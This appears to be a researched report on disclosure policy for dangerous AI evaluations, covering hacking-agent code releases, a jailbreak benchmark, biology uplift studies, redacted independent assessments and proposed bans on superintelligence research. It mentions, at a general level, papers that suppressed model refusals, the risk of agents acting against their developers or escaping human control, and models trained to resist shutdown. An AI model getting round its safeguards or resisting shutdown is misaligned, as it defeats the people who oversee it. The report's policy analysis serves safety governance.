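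The same knowledge helps people who want to misuse a model. Suppose a tester doubles a model's score on a hacking test by writing better software to organise the model's work. Anyone who copies that software gets the same improvement, and the software may well work on the next model too.

The warning in *The Singapore Consensus* about sharing sensitive methods applies to methods that draw more dangerous capabilities out of a model, not to methods that only test for them. In practice the two overlap, because finding out the most a model can do requires drawing more out of it. The distinction is still useful at the extremes. A recipe for retraining a model to stop refusing harmful requests makes the model more dangerous, at least for anyone with an open-weight model, whereas a rule for scoring answers doesn't.

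### What researchers have released so far

In research on AI hacking agents, authors decide for themselves what to publish. These agents combine a language model with software that lets it choose and carry out attacks on a computer system, usually to test the system's security. The software is a form of elicitation, so publishing its code makes an elicitation method public.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced such agents. Twenty-one of them (39 percent) released the code, and another six (11 percent) printed the attack prompts without the full code, so half the papers published something an attacker could use directly. Only four reported withholding the code or restricting access to it for security reasons, and the other 23 did not mention whether the code was available.

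The papers offered defenders much less. Although 31 of the 54 acknowledged that someone might misuse the work, only 17 gave defenders any advice, most of it general, such as tightening system security. Four gave advice specific to AI attackers. Happe and Cito found concrete countermeasures in eight papers, counting restricted access to the code as a countermeasure. Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards, but none reported telling the model's developer.

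Papers that released material were more likely than the others to mention misuse (70 percent against 44) and to include at least some defensive advice. The numbers are small, but carelessness alone does not seem to explain the releases.

The review covers only what the papers reported, so some researchers may have warned developers without writing about it. Also, one author did most of the classifying, discussing hard cases with the other, and two AI models checked the results. But Happe and Cito's criticism applies to their own work too, since their 2023 paper was one of the two early ones that started the habit of suppressing a model's refusals.

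It's hard to tell how much harm these releases did. Only one of the papers reported a new security flaw. The other papers' agents mostly automated known attacks, and ordinary defences work against those. The bigger worry is that an agent improves whenever someone connects it to a better model. Code that was harmless with a 2023 model may be dangerous with a 2026 one, yet only two of the 54 papers mentioned that better models would make their agent easier to abuse. Anyone deciding whether to release elicitation code should therefore consider the models of the next few years as well as the one they tested.

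Six security conferences now have ethics rules and reserve the right to reject papers that ignore them. Happe and Cito doubt this will change much, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms without doing anything to prevent them.

### How MLCommons decided what to release

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, was more careful with a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one.

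For each type of harmful content, they considered:

- how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has any lawful purpose
- how sophisticated the people likely to use it are
- whether those people lack information or lack materials

One more piece of information adds little danger if would-be attackers already know what to do but cannot get the materials, and much more if lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping them. Maple and colleagues also looked at whether an attack works on other models, whether people can use it on a large scale, and whether anyone can repair the weakness it exploits. All eight models in the test were open-weight, so no developer could repair every copy.

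MLCommons published an overall grade for each model, and results for each type of harm and each broad class of attack, combined across the models. It also published its scoring rules and the error rate of its automated judges. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and the names of the particular attacks, but kept complete records for authorised auditors and researchers. A member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks, which is a useful check, but a review by an outside critic would be more convincing.

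The prompts were withheld partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts, which would raise the models' scores without making them much safer. Any test with public questions has this second problem, even if its subject is harmless.

MLCommons also held back each model's results for particular types of harm because it could not yet measure them accurately enough. It had only 24 starting prompts for each type, and its automated judges made more errors than its target allowed. It plans to publish such results once it can include reliable margins of error.

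Weapons of mass harm will probably remain an exception. Maple and colleagues expect to only ever publish combined results for that category, because its worst outcomes are catastrophic and the need for specialised knowledge is a major obstacle to causing them. For child sexual exploitation, which they examined just as closely, they expect to publish results for each model, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. An offender could also use these results to choose a model, but many more people could use them to do good. That isn't true of a ranking of models by how readily they help with weapons.

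### Three tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what to publish from tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The Forum is an industry body, and the tiers reflect its member companies' early thinking after discussions with experts.

In Tier 1, which is for the public, a report should give the research question, the general area of biology, the type of test, the participants' backgrounds and the names of the models. It should also explain the analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. If the test is a set of questions, the report should include one example with any hazardous detail removed, such as the name of a virus. Results on tests that are already public should appear in full.

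Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, other AI developers and selected researchers. They may see detailed methods, a full interpretation of the results and complete threat models, which describe how an attack might unfold. For the most severe threats, though, even they should not see most of the threat model. Tier 2 also includes elicitation methods, listed as "model enhancements".

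Tier 3 is for the people responsible for guarding against the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. It covers specific ways to exploit a model, private test questions and the data used to train a model to do better at biology. The Frontier Model Forum would allow a weakness to be shared more widely once it has been fixed, or after a set period such as 12 months. A set period makes little sense for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

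The experts disagreed most about elicitation methods. Many wanted them to be public, but too few agreed to put them in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing general principles, such as whether the model could use tools, and the number of hours testers spent improving its performance. The number of hours is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a two-hour attempt from a two-month one and gives an attacker almost no help.

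Many of the disclosure tiers depend on the test result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, its developer might publish only the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because a reassuring claim depends on how hard the testers tried, so readers need to know their methods. Those methods also seem safer to publish, since they didn't produce anything dangerous. An alarming result needs less explanation, because the testers have seen the model do the dangerous thing.

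The asymmetry has two drawbacks. A method that fails on today's model might succeed on a later one. And if companies publish details only when the results are reassuring, readers can infer from a report with few details that the results were worrying. They learn little more from this if the company publishes the overall risk level anyway, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

The advice on naming models is less clear. One passage recommends naming any model already available to the public, so that outside experts can help reduce the danger. Another advises against naming a model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both apply to a public model with such a weakness, which is when testers would most need guidance. Telling the developer first and naming the model after it is fixed would resolve the conflict, if the developer can still change the model.

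### A study of novices and biology

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) is an uplift study that shows what a public report can contain. The researchers gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several of the leading AI models of 2025, and the others had only the internet. All the work was done on computers ("in silico").

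Ten participants had studied subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with AI for one task and without it for the next. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Most did a single long task, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

The main result was that novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase.

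| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | not compared here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. AI did not help them on one long virology task, where they scored 53.4 percent and novices without AI scored 58.2 percent. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of the advantage of having AI. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

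The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the score of novices who had AI. A more skilled user could therefore probably get considerably more from the same models. This is good evidence that testing with novices can underestimate the danger, and that a published guide to good elicitation could help novices do better.

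Zhang and colleagues left out anything someone could follow as instructions and reported mainly totals and averages. Some of their test questions came from private collections. They did publish the model names, the study design, the scores and a long list of problems with the study.

They acknowledged that the finding is an attention hazard, since untrained people could learn from it that AI can make up for some of their missing expertise. They published anyway because withholding it would hide a rapidly changing danger from the people who could prepare for it, and would slow work on safeguards and rules.

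That reason is convincing. People had been warning for years that chatbots might help someone make a biological weapon, and the models in the study were already on sale, so a tempted reader could have tried one. The study gave governments and developers something newer, a measurement of how large the effect is, which they need to decide how much to spend on safeguards.

The most sensitive finding is that 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This would interest an attacker, but developers also need it to improve the safeguards. Results like this are good candidates for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the developers before the public.

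The published details also let readers see that some of the claims are weaker than they sound. The 89.6 percent of participants who showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards could include people who never encountered one, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone defeated one. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Zhang and colleagues stress that answering questions on a computer is very different from growing a virus in a laboratory.

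A reader who saw only the headline, that novices with AI can outperform experts, could not have discovered any of this. Keeping the methods secret could therefore have made the attention hazard worse, because an alarming claim would have circulated without the details that make it less exciting.

### What readers lose when the evidence is secret

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much harder to check. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, internal data so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

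Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about the figure, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR also thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

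Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

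Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help its rivals move faster, which could make AI more dangerous for everyone. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders most need to see this kind of evidence, because another qualified reader might interpret it differently.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra makes a related argument about the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors can rely on agreed standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to rely on outside evaluators to certify safety, and argues that the field can't develop standards if it has to trust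 judgements whose basis it can't see. This is a strong objection to replacing publication with managed access, but a weaker one to using both.

Private access let METR catch something the public could not have found. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report that put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but "about double" would have told most readers more.

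The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such measurements to decide whether it has reached an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its models, which had a small sample and imprecise questions. METR's willingness to disagree with the company in public makes its conclusions more credible, even when readers can't see all the evidence.

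Heavy redaction can be avoided. In early 2026 METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. The later subject, how fast a company's research is moving and why, is much closer to its trade secrets.

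### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic's terms for reviewers have become less restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let the company veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto can influence a report even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know as they write that the company could.

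In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, similar to the access its own staff have. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

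Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

OpenAI announced its own agreements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each examine an agreed part of the company's work. They will publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

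Both companies can therefore remove material. Anthropic has given one team unusually broad access, while OpenAI has brought in more organisations with narrower assignments. Several evaluators are less likely to share a blind spot, but each may miss a problem that can be seen only by looking at the whole company. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter a good deal if a report covers a model it is about to release. A short delay to repair a weakness is reasonable, but one that lasts until after the launch would make the report much less useful.

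METR works with both companies, so it can compare them. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass knowledge between them. Companies will probably use that risk to justify further redactions.

The most important protection for readers is the evaluator's right to say that something is missing from a report and whether the conclusion depends on it. Without that right, a redacted report can look complete. METR had this right at Anthropic, and every agreement of this kind should include it. The company gives up very little, since the evaluator can say that evidence is missing without revealing it.

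### What to publish and what to share under conditions

Thresholds have the strongest case for publication. A threshold is the test result that would make a company add safeguards or stop a release, and knowing it is of almost no use to an attacker. If the threshold is secret, the company can move it after seeing the result. *The Singapore Consensus* says even competitors may gain from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds. A developer might aim to finish just below a public threshold, but outsiders can then at least argue about the result, as the 1.97 case shows.

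Overall scores should usually be public too, with margins of error and a comparison with what people can do without the model. The main exception is a detailed breakdown that would direct attackers to a model with a serious, unrepaired weakness. A company can publish the general level of risk first and add the breakdown once the weakness is fixed.

Most test questions should stay private, even when they contain nothing hazardous, because people and models can learn the answers in advance. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests. A few harmless published examples are enough to show readers what kind of test was used. Evaluators need the full set, but ideally the developer of the model being tested should not see it. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends a system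 in which the evaluator cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the evaluator runs.

Transcripts, which record what the tester asked and how the model answered, are the best evidence of why a model failed. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that a model's written reasoning can help distinguish a refusal from a real limit. But when a model succeeds at a dangerous test, the transcript contains both the method and the harmful answer. Testers should therefore share full transcripts of such tests only under managed access, though they can safely publish many of the failures.

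The public should know roughly how testers tried to elicit dangerous capabilities, including how long they spent, which tools the model had, and whether they removed its safeguards or retrained it. Working code, exact prompts and training recipes for dangerous subjects should go only to people who need them to test or protect a model. The case for releasing code is stronger for hacking agents than for biology, because defenders can run an agent against their own systems and fix the flaws it finds. That case is weaker if researchers don't help defenders do this, as in most of the papers Happe and Cito reviewed.

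Managed access is more practical here than it was for the H5N1 papers in 2012, when nobody had a system ready. Charnock and colleagues list methods that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and confidentiality agreements. Evaluators can also run many tests through a controlled connection without receiving a copy of the model. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also pay for the staff time these precautions take.

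Choosing who gets access is harder. The Frontier Model Forum would share its second tier with "trusted members of the research community" but does not explain how a researcher becomes one. A university scientist who suspects that a company's tests are too weak may have an especially good reason to see the methods but be unlikely to get access.

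## Should some AI research not be done at all?

Managed access, redactions and delays apply to research that is already done. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that for some technologies this is too late. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules). A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities, but Joy expected these technologies to need neither, so that knowledge alone would let a small group cause mass destruction with things that could copy themselves.

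Joy considered and rejected defences such as a shield of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones, like an immune system for the planet. The shield might malfunction and attack living things. The remaining option was relinquishment, which for Joy meant restricting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

The main precedent in Joy's essay is biological weapons. The United States gave them up unconditionally because it realised that they were hard to develop but would be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. This precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The treaty also didn't restrict the rest of biology, whereas Joy wanted limits on knowledge itself.

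The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, thought the remedy was far too broad. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called the new technologies inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he added that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because it comes from a long trend towards smaller components across many projects with different aims. He argued that abandoning such broad fields would only push them underground. He preferred "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up specific dangerous work within a field. One example was a proposed rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

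The philosopher Max More agreed that fine-grained relinquishment could reduce the dangers, but in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* he called Joy's version a utopian fantasy that would become a "frightening dystopia" if governments enforced it. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose what to give up. In excerpts from the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observed that people still can't say whether cars have been good or bad on balance. That is a reason not to give up whole fields, but people can judge that a particular engineered virus would be a bad idea without adding up every effect of biotechnology.

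### The Asilomar moratorium

Biologists had already tried fine-grained relinquishment. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a few colleagues met to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, and in July they published an open letter in *Science*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked researchers not to do experiments with animal tumour viruses, or experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first in the history of science. (In 1939 a few physicists had asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data, but that was withholding.)

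The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on guidelines that let most of the work resume with precautions.

Several things made the moratorium easy to keep. The technique was new, so few laboratories could use it, and the people asking for restraint included some who would otherwise have done the experiments. They named particular experiments and promised a conference to decide what to do next. No company had a product to lose, and biologists had plenty of other work in the meantime.

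Critics of the comparison with AI point mainly to money. Berg himself later wrote that most of the scientists of the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now work for companies. Biologists also knew how to contain microbes and could use weakened strains that would die outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally trusted way to contain a model that is better at hacking than they are. AI does resemble the biology of 1974 in that only a handful of organisations can do the most advanced work, but it would be much harder to get them to agree on when a moratorium should end.

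### What the AI proposals would stop

In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted a pause of "at least 6 months", and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories refused (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The letter covered only training, so researchers could still have studied existing models and invented better methods. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a draft treaty limiting the computing power anyone could use to train AI.

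In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would be substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The ban would last until the work had strong public support and there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. The signatories did not specify which of today's projects count as developing superintelligence.

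*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so nobody could train another model on that scale, although people could keep using the existing ones. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

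The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to stay equally strict (16 ÷ 3^2.5 ≈ 1). Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

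Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal. The halt could last decades, for example until researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems.

The most prominent newer proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, Cappelletti reports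 in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", in the words of the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

The bill's reach depends largely on its clause about "precursors", which would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of these traits is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can already do. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but the bill's wording supports its argument here. Taken literally, the clause would make leading models illegal to possess.

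Other politicians have chosen different targets. Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" on self-improvement alone. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), which Sanders drafted in March, would halt data centre construction without restricting research. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

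### Why stop before the discovery

Supporters of these bans argue that some results cannot be undone. Joy wrote that a bomb-maker has to mine and refine uranium, but anyone can copy an idea. Anyone can also copy a trained model once its weights get out. Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes the necessary controls more intrusive. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, governments need to watch only for attempts to train one, but afterwards they also have to watch everyone who might be running a copy.

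Stopping also gets harder as the work nears completion. Robert Oppenheimer led the effort to build the atomic bomb because he feared Hitler would get one, but the work continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thought momentum was the likely reason, since the first test was almost ready. An AI company that has spent billions of dollars on a training run would have a similar reason to finish it.

This argument is strong for new viruses and more capable models, but not for software flaws, which exist whether or not anyone looks for them. It also works only if someone knows in advance which step is dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can reliably predict this, so they set a low limit. But a low limit also stops a lot of harmless work, which is worth giving up only if the worst outcome is very bad and not too unlikely.

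They think it meets both conditions. Many experts, they report, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions, not measurements, but even 1 percent would be alarming. What matters for a ban, however, is how much of the risk it removes:

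benefit of a ban = (risk without the ban − risk with the ban) × harm

A 10 percent risk does not justify a ban unless the ban would lower that risk. If only careful developers obey the ban, it could even raise the risk.

### If rivals carry on

Scher and colleagues agree that one country cannot do this alone. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The AI critic Gary Marcus accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he objects to a permanent, unilateral ban. The bill's sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, since the United Nations never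 adopted the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949.

The best reply is that rivals continue partly because they expect one another to continue. Sanders' office notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such offers are easy to make while nobody is in a position to accept them, but a reliable way to check what everyone else is doing would test them.

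Checking large training runs seems achievable, since they need thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Research is much harder to check. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. It helps that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. But that advantage is shrinking as AI does more of the research, because inspectors can't find a secret project by looking for missing scientists if AI is doing most of the work.

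Companies have also made promises that depend on what their own models can do, rather than on what their rivals do. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each said they would stop or delay work if their technology outran their safeguards. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which withheld its Mythos-class models from general release for two months, though a company can keep training its next model while it delays a release.

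### What defenders would lose

People cannot prepare for a danger that nobody has studied. If Anthropic had not trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the software flaws it found would still have existed, and a less careful developer might have found them first. The same is true of weaknesses in encryption, which the US government asked AI companies in 2026 to stop looking for.

Supporters of a ban reply that knowing about a danger does not always produce a defence. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in software, Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack systems that nobody has repaired yet. The need for defence therefore justifies plenty of research on existing models, which a ban on training stronger ones would still allow. Training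 a stronger model for defence is justified only if defenders will get it well before attackers do.

Some developers hope to use AI to solve the alignment problem. If that would work, a ban would take away the best tool for the job. Scher and colleagues doubt it would, because a model weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. Nobody knows whether a model could be both capable enough and safe enough, and people's views on a long halt depend heavily on whether they think one could.

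### Separating dangerous work from useful work

Since hacking ability comes with general programming skill, there is often no separate hacking project to ban. Joy anticipated this problem, writing that relinquishment is harder to verify when the forbidden work is harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Verification was fairly easy for nuclear technology, because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and other countries could detect the radioactivity from a test.

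One way to avoid the problem is to limit something measurable, such as computing power. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would break MIRI's limit whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess at anyone's intentions. But the limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the treaty also restricts research, and somebody then has to judge what that research is for. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. That might work, but it would also block new methods that made models cheaper or more reliable. The objection is therefore stronger against banning research than against limiting computing power.

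### If progress returns all at once

A pause on training doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. Suppose the pause lasts two years, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the supply of chips doubles each year. When the pause ends, developers can do the equivalent of 3² × 2² = 36 times as much training as before. They could jump straight to a level of ability that they would otherwise have reached through several models, each of which testers could have studied.

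If Paul Christiano's guesses about speeding up AI hold in reverse, a one-day pause gains a day now but loses half a day later. Time later is worth at least twice as much, so the pause gains nothing overall. It would then need some other benefit, such as giving governments time to set up inspections.

The best reply to concerns about a sudden jump in AI capabilities is to restrict chips and research as well as training, so that less progress builds up, and then to lift the limits in steps. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place, and they admit that a country breaking the agreement might then build superintelligence quickly. Without those chips and the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more. A broader ban therefore reduces the danger of a sudden jump, but it requires much greater sacrifices.

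### When a narrow ban could work

A ban on one specific kind of project largely avoids the problem of a sudden jump, because the rest of the field keeps advancing and testers keep seeing new models. But to be workable, a ban must also let researchers know before they start whether it covers their project. A ban on deliberately training a model to resist being shut down does this, while a ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence does not, because developers can't know which traits those are. Whether a ban on self-improving AI is clear enough depends on how it is written. It would be much clearer if it applied only to systems that design and train their successors without human approval, and not to those that write code for human engineers.

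The banned work should also require something scarce that inspectors can see, such as a large cluster of chips. A ban on a method of retraining open-weight models that takes little compute would be very hard to enforce. People are more likely to obey a ban if they lose little by it, as most biologists did in 1974. Few companies want a model that resists being shut down, so most would lose little from a ban on building one. But some safety researchers train small models to misbehave in order to study the problem, and they would need an exemption.

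A temporary ban needs a clear way to end. The Asilomar moratorium had a conference to settle what came next, whereas the biology funding pause had a nine-month timetable but lasted more than three years. Someone should be responsible for deciding when to end the ban and for the work that has to happen first, such as building a containment method or a system of inspections.

Even a ban that met all these conditions would not satisfy the people most worried about superintelligence. They fear general progress in AI, and a narrow ban is easier to accept largely because it lets that progress continue.

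## What happened when the US government asked AI companies to stop code-breaking research?

The closest thing so far to a narrow ban on AI research began in the autumn of 2026. According to several news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked the leading AI companies to pause research that uses their models to look for weaknesses in cryptography. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, has not publicly confirmed the request, so most of what outsiders know about the pause comes from unnamed sources. The findings that led up to the pause are better documented because the companies announced them publicly.

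### What cryptography protects

Cryptography uses hard mathematical problems and secret keys to keep information private and to prove where it came from. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electrical grids among the things cryptography protects. When someone opens a web page, a digital signature shows that the site is genuine, and a cipher then scrambles the traffic.

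Much of this depends on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two older systems based on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve them, because it would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster. Nobody has built one, but the US standards agency, NIST, has already approved replacements, called the post-quantum standards, that use different mathematics.

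Switching to quantum-resistant encryption is slow. Executive Gov describes official advice to start by identifying critical data, listing everywhere an organisation uses cryptography, and working out which systems depend on which. Some equipment cannot run the new methods, so its owners have to replace it. The NSA once estimated that new cryptography could take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with the most important systems due in 2030 and 2031.

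An upgrade also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a press release in which the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

### HAWK and the lattice papers

Nobody had deployed HAWK, the candidate signature scheme whose weakness Anthropic published in July, so the attack exposed no one's data. Anthropic estimated that the attack reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. The designers withdrew HAWK from the standards contest because a secure version would be too inefficient to compete, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

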